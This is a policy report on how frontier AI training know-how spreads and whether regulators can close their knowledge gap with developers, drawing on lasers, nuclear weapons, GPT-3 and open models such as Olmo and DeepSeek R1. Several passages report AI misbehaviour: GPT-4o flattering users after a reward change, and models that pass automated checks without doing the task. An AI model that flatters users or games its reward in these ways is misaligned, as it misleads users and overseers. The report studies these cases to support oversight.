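# How frontier AI training know-how spreads, and whether regulators' knowledge gap can close

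## What training know-how is, and what would make the gap temporary or structural

Large language models are the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable ones, and they know much more than any government about why each model behaves as it does. Regulators mostly lack these companies' training know-how, which is what a team must know to train a capable model and to understand why it turned out as it did.

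Whether the gap is temporary or structural matters because people disagree about who should correct a model that behaves badly, whether by retraining, restricting or withdrawing it. One argument for leaving this to the developer is that only the developer knows how it made the model. That argument weakens if outsiders can gain that knowledge.

Several writers on AI regulation use a version of it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, discuss a scheme in which a developer chooses its own safety measures, then submits a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. One reason they give for preferring this scheme to detailed government rules is that developers know more than regulators and know it earlier, and some of what they know may be hard to convey even where the law requires them to share it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024),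 in *From Principles to Rules*, add that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them more and give them unrestricted access to the models. The law student Mark Thomas goes further in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He wants the companies to write binding rules for one another, subject to a public agency's approval, much as American brokers do.

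None of these writers would leave the final decision to developers. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They want regulators to build expertise urgently, and they expect rules to become more specific as that expertise grows. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours giving officials strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it, partly because this lets them learn. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes the danger if regulators don't learn: a company can share a selected part of its evidence, and a regulator with no other source will decide on that part alone.

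Developers also have a different argument for keeping control. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when the parties instructing Claude disagree about safety. Its reason for Claude's deference is that humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values deserve trust. This reason supports human control without settling which humans should have it. Critics writing in Lawfare object that the document keeps ultimate authority with Anthropic while overstating its own legitimacy. The case for the developer's control needs a further premise, and an obvious candidate is that the developer knows more than others, which, unlike most premises in this debate, can be tested with evidence.

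### How a team trains a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are used to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) across a very large body of text.

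The procedure is simple to state, but it involves difficult choices: which text to use and in what proportions, what to filter out, how large to make the network, how far to move the weights at each step, and what to do when a run becomes unstable. Thomas puts the computing cost of frontier models in the billions of dollars, so a team has to test these choices on small trial runs instead of repeating the full run, and guess which results will hold at full size.

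A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, the name for all the later stages, turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the team collects answers written by people or by existing models and trains the new model to imitate them. The team decides what a good answer looks like and who writes it. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

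The work a training team does depends heavily on where the scores come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The team chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides how strongly to train the model towards the raters' preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. The team has to find tasks of the right difficulty and stop the model from passing the check without doing the task.

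Developers often combine several signals, most simply by making the total reward a weighted sum, *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is one signal's score and each *w* its weight. OpenAI notes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The International AI Safety Report finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so these choices probably make up a growing share of training know-how.

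### Recipes, tacit knowledge and open models

Some of this know-how is written down as a recipe, which covers the data mixture, the stages, the algorithms, the settings and the code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in a study of nuclear weapons design, defined as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some tacit knowledge could easily be written down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), which quotes this definition, gives the example of Iranian engineers who had ample information about centrifuges but still lost a number of them, until they found that technicians assembling the parts with bare hands left enough sweat to unbalance the machines. Nobody had told them about gloves, though it would have taken only a sentence. Other tacit knowledge is harder to put into words, such as a feel for which trial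 run to believe, or the skill of the experienced testers who spend time with each new OpenAI model before launch, a job that the company says involves an element of "judgment and taste".

Thomas says that the details a regulator needs are proprietary or tacit. The two are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. A law can require a company to hand over a proprietary training log. The ability to read that log is tacit, and although no law can make an engineer transfer it, a regulator can hire the engineer or train its own.

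Companies and research groups also give knowledge away, though some release much more than others. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if its developer withholds everything else. Outsiders can run it, test it and train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use these to look for when a behavior appeared and what data preceded it. If they have only the weights, they can still study the behavior and try to remove it, but they have to guess how it arose.

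### The three parts of the gap

This report divides the gap between developers and regulators into three parts to make it easier to study. General know-how is the ability to train capable models of a given kind, and it includes recipes and tacit skill. Model-specific knowledge covers one model's data, training logs, failed runs and internal tests. The third part is the staff, computing power and legal access needed to use either kind of knowledge.

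The gap is temporary if it shrinks as outsiders learn published methods, and structural if it persists because developers create or withhold new knowledge as fast as the old spreads. Regulators can learn a great deal and still face a structural gap if they are always learning about the generation of models before last.

| Part of the gap | What we should see if it is temporary | What we should see if it is structural |
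|---|---|---|
| General know-how | Outsiders reproduce new methods, with shorter and shorter delays | Outsiders reproduce old methods while developers move on to unpublished ones |
| Model-specific knowledge | Developers routinely disclose the records of each model, by choice or under law, and outsiders can interpret them | Each new model brings new records that stay inside the company |
| Means | Public bodies gain staff, computing power and legal access fast enough to keep up | Public bodies stay short of one or more of these even where the methods are public |

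General know-how could spread to every university while knowledge about specific models stayed with their developers, because someone who knows how to train models still does not know what went into another developer's model. Each release adds new facts of this kind, so this part of the gap will persist unless someone discloses them.

Legal access varies by jurisdiction. According to Schuett and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. In the United States, a Hoover Institution paper describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may voluntarily share models with federal evaluators, and which may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. An evaluator who receives a model this way can test it at length without seeing any training logs.

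If Schuett and colleagues are right that judging a company's safety practices is significantly easier than specifying them, a regulator does not have to close the whole gap. It would need enough know-how to recognise a bad explanation, which is less than it takes to train a frontier model. But Buhl and colleagues themselves point out that regulators who only review what companies propose may rely on the industry for information and develop less expertise of their own. An arrangement adopted because regulators know too little could therefore help to keep the gap open.

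### From leading developers to regulators

The gap can close through the ordinary spread of knowledge only if know-how travels from the leading developers to rival companies, then to public researchers, and then to regulators. Most studies test only the first two links, by checking whether a competitor matched a model or whether a research group reproduced a published result. Even the histories of lasers and nuclear weapons mainly follow people who were trying to build these technologies.

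Such studies can refute the claim that only the original developer could ever have the know-how, but they cannot establish that a regulator has it. A rival company has engineers, chips and a commercial reason to pay for both. An agency may have none of these, and would need to compete with the salaries at the firms it oversees to recruit engineers. But the agency does not have to build anything, so it may need less know-how than a successful reproduction takes.

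Model-specific knowledge hardly passes along this chain, because rival companies do not have one another's logs. Regulators would need to get it directly from developers. Disclosure rules and investigative powers would allow this, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in the developers' offices.

### An example: why does this model flatter its users?

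On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A regulator might have asked why the update made the model behave this way.

General know-how is enough for a good first answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and people often approve of answers that agree with them, so a reward based on approval can teach flattery. An outside expert could say this without any help from OpenAI, and could train a small model to demonstrate it. The expert could also explain why a modest change might have a large effect. In an invented example, the main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9.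 If approval carries 30 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62, but at 40 per cent the flattering one does, by 0.66 to 0.64.

The expert cannot supply the actual signals, their weights, or what the company knew before launch. Outsiders learned only the part of this that OpenAI chose to disclose. According to its post, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. No launch test tracked flattery. Trials with a small number of users looked good, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The post gives no weights, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. This was the company's second explanation. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*,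 had found the first "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one.

A later case shows how internal records can help explain a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Users could see the habit, but OpenAI could also see that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. Its researchers then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher. The habit had spread to responses without that personality, and the words appeared in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

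OpenAI did not know the answer at first and took months to find it. Its advantage was access to the records it needed. A regulator with sound general know-how and the same records could have run the same comparison or checked OpenAI's, but without the records it could only have offered a plausible guess.

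## How know-how spread in earlier cases: lasers, nuclear weapons and GPT-3

People have often tried to learn a technology from its makers' written accounts, and researchers have recorded how well this worked in a few cases. These cases concern general know-how, the first part of the gap, and show what written accounts can leave out even when the makers share them willingly.

### The TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. Physicists called it the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler of its two designs could build another in a few days.

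*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill of building the TEA laser spread from North America to Britain. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories in 1971 by asking each one who else was working on the laser. He found no others when he sent a questionnaire to every physics department, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The case suits this kind of study because it is easy to tell whether a laser works.

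Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although much had already been published and several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Everyone who successfully taught the skill had already built a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

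Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Laboratories that welcomed visitors often answered questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask could miss the important points. The British universities mostly saw one another as competitors and got their help from a government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them as competitors.

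But transfers also failed where nobody was hiding anything, because the builders did not know which features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory could not machine them that precisely, and Collins estimates that working with others would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Yet a third laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had a working laser with electrodes made from lengths of aluminium banister rail. A British group outside the sample built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

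Collins chose this case to illustrate an argument, and he admits that a new, experimental field probably suits that argument unusually well. Most of the early articles were also written to claim priority, not to teach. He mentions a later article that gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory planned to follow it but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory's laser had worked. His study therefore provides strong evidence about ordinary scientific papers but only weak evidence about instructions written for people who want to build the laser.

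His own experience is encouraging for regulators. Presumably because he was not a competitor, one laboratory showed him apparatus that it had hidden from a visiting scientist. Regulators are not competitors either. But he had to ask detailed technical questions to get one admission about withheld information, and a regulator's staff would need to know enough to ask such questions.

### Nuclear weapons design

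Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the idea that skill has to pass in person, because states have had strong reasons and large budgets to copy them. In a 1995 study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them American, and compared these accounts with the histories of national programmes.

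Nuclear weapons designers relied on computer simulations of explosions, but these left out some of the physics, and the laboratories had to adjust them to fit real tests. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good. Designers used what they called judgment to decide which parts of a simulation to trust. By their account, a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

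The designers had an interest in saying that judgment depended on nuclear tests, because a ban on testing was under discussion and this was a reason to continue. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their simulations.

The national nuclear weapons programmes provide separate evidence. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. Copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Some of the scientists Britain had sent to Los Alamos wrote a working manual from memory, but Britain's attempt to copy the bomb took five years and produced a different design. Pakistan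 reportedly received a tested Chinese design but still needed several years to master one of its main parts.

These delays reflect more than the time needed to recreate tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, an enormous industrial job, and the countries differed in urgency and resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that how long the design work alone would have taken cannot be determined from the record. They also concede that the first test in every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill can hardly spread at all.

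Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a cleaner comparison. It could draw on existing nuclear material and had access to the documents at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests in 1953 failed badly. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, calls this an excellent example of the difficulty. The example is weaker than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Iraq is better evidence on whether a state can make up for a lack of skill by buying what it needs. It acquired specialised equipment, relevant software and a thorough collection of published research, but after some fifteen years of work it still had no weapon by 1991. A shortage of skilled people was a major reason, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also set the programme back.

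This record fits well with Dennis's conclusion that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but that a determined state can still succeed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi go further and argue that the knowledge could be lost. If nobody designed or tested nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, the people with the skill would die, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it even with full written records. A three-year pause in testing that began in 1958 is a small precedent. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, the laboratories learned that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons.

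That episode shows judgment weakening within a few years, not a whole technology disappearing. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that later builders would know the task was possible, that the nuclear power industry would preserve some of the skills, and that a crude weapon might need less judgment than the advanced ones their interviewees had designed. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the dismantling of materials and institutions. This seems right, because a state that kept its materials, institutions and reasons for wanting a bomb could train people again.

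### GPT-3 and its replication

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing the design and training settings of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. Other organisations therefore had a partial recipe and clear evidence that it worked.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, examines what happened over the next two years. It covers nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, based on design and the amount of computation used in training, and he included two weaker ones for other reasons. He worked mainly from public documents and consulted about thirty people, roughly half of whom had experience developing large language models. Many of his figures are rough, and some of his ranges span a factor of ten.

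DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first group to deliberately replicate GPT-3, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, almost two years after the original. On the fourteen benchmarks that Cottier could compare, OPT-175B was on average about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
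| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (range $5–33 million) | $1.7 million (range $1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million (range $15–130 million) | $6 million (range $4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips, since the ones Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The fall is therefore weak evidence about know-how. The smaller team is better evidence, because Meta could follow many of OpenAI's choices and use free software for training large models, some of it written after GPT-3 came out. Even so, the two projects took nearly the same number of days. Most of the 23 months between the two publications passed before Meta's project began, so the delay mainly reflects when somebody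 with the means decided to try.

Cottier ranks access to computing power as the largest barrier to building such a model, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Data and algorithms mattered much less, partly because most of the ideas were public. He also suggests that money and skill can partly substitute for each other. With about $2 million for computing, a replication in 2022 would have needed the staff and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories. With about $10 million, a team could have afforded more failures, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough.

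According to Rethink Priorities, the strongest developers, DeepMind and Google, already had the engineers, data and chips, but were held back because they had not appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably larger models improved. Knowing that a bomb could be built had also helped later nuclear programmes, which could concentrate on methods that had already worked.

Published details helped smaller groups more. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, copied many of GPT-3's published settings, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month. He estimates that the lack of suitable open code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks. The ranges around these estimates are wide, but the difference makes sense because a more experienced team can work out missing details faster. EleutherAI's model ended up with 20 billion parameters and never reached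 GPT-3's size.

Until May 2022, organisations mainly obtained GPT-3-like models by building their own, usually with small changes to published methods. None of the nine models that Cottier identified from this period had widely available weights. This changed when Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B to approved researchers, and downloading weights replaced building as the main way to obtain such a model. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could get the OPT-175B weights, many more than had ever built a GPT-3-like model.

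This spread the models much faster than the skill of making them. Similarly, a British laboratory that had failed to build a TEA laser bought a working one from a Canadian firm, but its staff did not learn how to build one from the purchase. A regulator can likewise download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly without learning how to train one.

### How far the comparison holds

Software avoids some of the problems that the physicists Collins studied had in copying lasers. A seemingly exact copy of a laser could fail because of a physical difference nobody had noticed, but a copied program contains every instruction in the original, and copied weights are the same numbers. When a developer releases the code it ran, outsiders get even the settings its engineers thought too trivial to mention in a paper. They still can't learn from the code why the engineers chose those settings or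 which alternatives failed.

Trial and error is also easier in AI training than in nuclear weapons design. Nuclear designers could not put instruments where they most wanted measurements without ruining the device, and the explosion destroyed any nearby. A training team can record a run at every step and restart it from any checkpoint. Anyone with the hardware, code and data can repeat a failed run with one setting changed, so a novice can learn a lot cheaply from small models.

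At full scale, however, repeated attempts become expensive again. If the estimates in the table are right, about three-quarters of the computing cost of GPT-3 went on work other than the final run, with a similar proportion for OPT-175B. Outsiders who copy the final recipe avoid some of that expense but miss what the team learned from it. Engineers rely on small trial runs, much as the weapons designers had to judge from simulations and a limited number of tests. That judgment may still pass mainly between people who work together. Cottier's ranking of expertise as the second barrier is consistent with this, but he did not study how engineers learn, and nobody has studied a training team the way Collins studied the laser builders.

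Some judgment later turns into ordinary equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. Free training software has done something similar for language models. So has research on how large a model should be for a given budget. The computation needed for training is roughly

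*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula for predicting a model's error from *N* and *D*. Cottier used it to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should do as well as GPT-3 with about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. A choice that had called for judgment in 2020 had become a calculation that any student could do.

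By then, the leading developers were working on other problems. A formula or software library passes on what its authors knew when they released it, which may not include their newest skills. Iraq's experience is another reason not to expect too much from tools, since after buying them the country still needed people who could use them well.

Reproducing a result is also different from understanding it. The weapons designers knew that a simulation could predict the right yield for the wrong reasons, because several explanations might fit the same measurement. Similarly, a team that matches another model's benchmark scores has shown that it can train an equally capable model, but it may still be unable to explain the original model's behaviour.

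### What to expect of published AI recipes

If AI recipes spread as these technologies did, experienced teams with enough computing power should be able to reproduce most of them, and more quickly as tools improve. Teams that have only a paper should often fall short at first, then trace the problem to some detail missing from the paper. This should happen less when working code is released. Groups without experienced staff should struggle even with the same documents. If they do just as well, tacit knowledge matters less in AI than it did for lasers and nuclear weapons.

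Regulators start from a weak position by this standard. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no state laboratory, university or small company had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years he studied. French research agencies paid for the computing behind BLOOM, a model of similar size, but the company Hugging Face led the work. A regulator whose staff only read documents would resemble the people who had all the details of the TEA laser but could not teach anyone to build it. The comparison is a little unfair, because regulators need only judge models, not build them. Still, regulators have good reason to employ people who have trained models, and the pause in nuclear testing suggests that those people would need to keep training them.

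All of this assumes there will be recipes to learn from. In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than they had in the previous three years. If the leaders stop publishing, outsiders will depend on the developers that still release their work, and on how much of the recipe they include.

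## What the OLMo, DeepSeek and Llama releases disclose and leave out

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes almost everything it uses to train its Olmo language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights and a detailed account of its methods, but discloses much less about its data. Meta lets people download its Llama models and was once more transparent than most large developers, but has since fallen behind. Their releases show how much training know-how people have written down, and what a company can still withhold while giving its models away.

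### How Ai2 chose the data for Olmo 3

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how both were trained. Pretraining the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula *C* = 6*ND*, a little over three times as many as GPT-3 needed in 2020. The recipe therefore describes a model that is fairly small by current standards.

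Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents and filtered out spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut this to 9.7 billion. Ai2 then added academic PDFs, code, mathematical pages and some smaller sources to make a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, from which it drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion. Web pages make up 76 per cent of the mix, PDFs 14 per cent and code 7 per cent. Anyone can download both the pool and the mix.

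An experienced engineer might choose such proportions by feel. Ai2 turned much of the choice into a calculation. Its researchers trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures of text. As a rule of thumb they used five times as many models as there were categories to mix. They then scored each model on questions with known answers, using

bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(answer) ÷ number of bytes in the answer.

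A lower score is better. The measure suits models that are too weak to answer the questions, because it registers even a small rise in the probability of the right answer. For each task, the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. They did not let any category repeat more than about four to seven times. On models with a billion parameters, the resulting web mixture beat the natural proportions on average but did worse on 13 of the 54 tasks.

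Ai2 still made some choices by judgment. It fixed the ratio of web text to code by hand while it searched for the best mix of programming languages. It also tried the calculated web proportions in the next stage of training, but they brought no improvement, so it went back to the natural proportions.

That next stage, called midtraining, used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. To test a dataset with little compute, the team trained a model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion tokens of web text, then usually compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. They also report what they rejected, including four parts of a synthetic dataset called Nemotron that did worse than ordinary text. They kept one other part of that dataset.

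The team also tested complete mixtures at full length, partly to see how much favouring one skill would weaken others. A mixture heavy in mathematics and code scored 60.8 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, compared with 77.4. Outsiders can see from these results why Ai2 chose its final mixture, but the record is incomplete because Ai2 reports only three of its five main rounds of full-length tests.

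### Post-training, logs and mistakes

After a short stage that taught the base model to handle long documents, Ai2 trained a reasoning version of Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then RLVR. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate reward model used in RLHF. Ai2 released the dataset for each step, the training code and the logs. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside catalogue, lists the pretraining data, fine-tuning data and weights of the updated version, Olmo 3.1, as available.

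Ettinger and colleagues openly describe how much trial and error post-training took. They explain that the theory is less developed than for pretraining, so they had to run each stage several times to find good settings. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, and ran each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Preference training should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the computing cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning runs for the original release lasted about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to similar problems.

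Ai2 also reports mistakes in its data. A model can score well on a test because it saw the answers in training, so Ai2 built a tool to find and remove test questions from the midtraining data. The first version failed on one well-known reading test because of a processing error. The corrected tool found complete test sets inside public datasets that other developers also use. Removing them lowered some scores substantially and left others unchanged. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model did better without the leaked questions, apparently because they were formatted differently from the test.

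Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. As with GPT-3, that covers only part of the work. It excludes the research Ai2 did to develop the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Ai2 also stopped its best reinforcement learning run long before the gains ran out. After the release, it resumed the run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which raised the score on one test of following instructions by more than 20 points, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's post announcing the models.

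A careful reader of these documents could learn much about how a training team works, including some things that journal articles usually omit. A regulator's staff could also use the logs to practise reading training records before asking a company for its own. But the logs mainly record what happened in a run, and include much less about what engineers noticed in them or why the team abandoned ideas before testing them.

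### Tracing a behaviour to the training data

Suppose users complain that an Olmo model flatters them, as GPT-4o did in 2025. A researcher could start with OlmoTrace, an Ai2 tool that InfoQ (2025) describes as showing users how a model's outputs connect to specific training data. The researcher might find suspicious examples, but this would not prove that they caused the flattery, since thousands of other passages could have had the same effect.

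The saved checkpoints narrow the search. If the model starts to flatter people only after preference training, the researcher can check whether the preferred answer in the pairs used for that step is usually the more flattering one. The decisive test is to remove the pairs that favor flattery, repeat the step from the checkpoint before it, and see whether the flattery goes away. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o, because the company released neither the checkpoints nor the data.

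Ai2 ran a similar test on a simpler behaviour. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the team wanted to know whether to include examples with these markers in midtraining. Models trained on such examples kept printing the markers in their answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. To find out whether the chat layout or the markers were responsible, the researchers kept the layout but replaced the markers with ordinary words. The score was 46.02, which pointed to the markers. The score had fallen mainly because the stray markers prevented the grading program from finding the answers, and the models could still do the mathematics. A regulator who saw only the score would not have known this.

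According to Ai2, other researchers have used its releases to study models' unintended behaviours, gaps in their medical knowledge, the origins of their reasoning and their reuse of human writing.

Even a fully open model can inherit behaviour that outsiders can explain only in part, because some of its training data may come from models whose developers disclose less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining data, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into quiz questions. A researcher could trace one of Olmo's habits to these examples but could not find out why OpenAI's models wrote that way.

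### Smaller models from Ai2, and other open developers

Ai2 followed Olmo 3.1 with Olmo Hybrid, which uses a different network design. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a family of five base models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The largest has less than a tenth as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) explains that researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. The release includes the training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

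Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, so even a small agency could reproduce the whole run, then repeat it with changes. The largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines. Because Ai2 trained all five models with the same recipe, researchers can also test how well results carry over to larger models. A line fitted to the four smaller models' benchmark scores predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is so short that the result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The five are also base models. Ai2 shows that post-training can improve their mathematics, but Olmicro has no counterpart to the full assistant and reasoning versions of Olmo 3.

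Other developers besides Ai2 release training data and code with their weights. Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus, LLM360's K2-V2 and Gaperon as fully open. They put Nvidia's Nemotron Nano in the open-weight group, even though Ai2 took training text from published Nemotron datasets. So in 2025 Nvidia was sharing useful parts of its recipe, but not all of it by Ai2's standard.

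### What DeepSeek published about R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering a question. The company released the weights and a first paper in January 2025, then added the training cost, hardware, types of data and safety test results during peer review for the journal *Nature*. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is specific about reinforcement learning but vague about pretraining.

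The team first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any fine-tuning on human examples. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward for being correct and another for using the required format, and added the two with equal weight. The training software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

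*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ, its advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason a team needs questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The method, called group relative policy optimisation, does not need the second large model that an older technique uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

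R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The paper gives the main settings, including the learning rate, 32 questions per step and a total of 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The paper also gives the clip ratio for R1, which limits how strongly one update can change the model. Someone repeating the work without it could lose weeks, because a value that is too low weakens the training and one that is too high can make it unstable.

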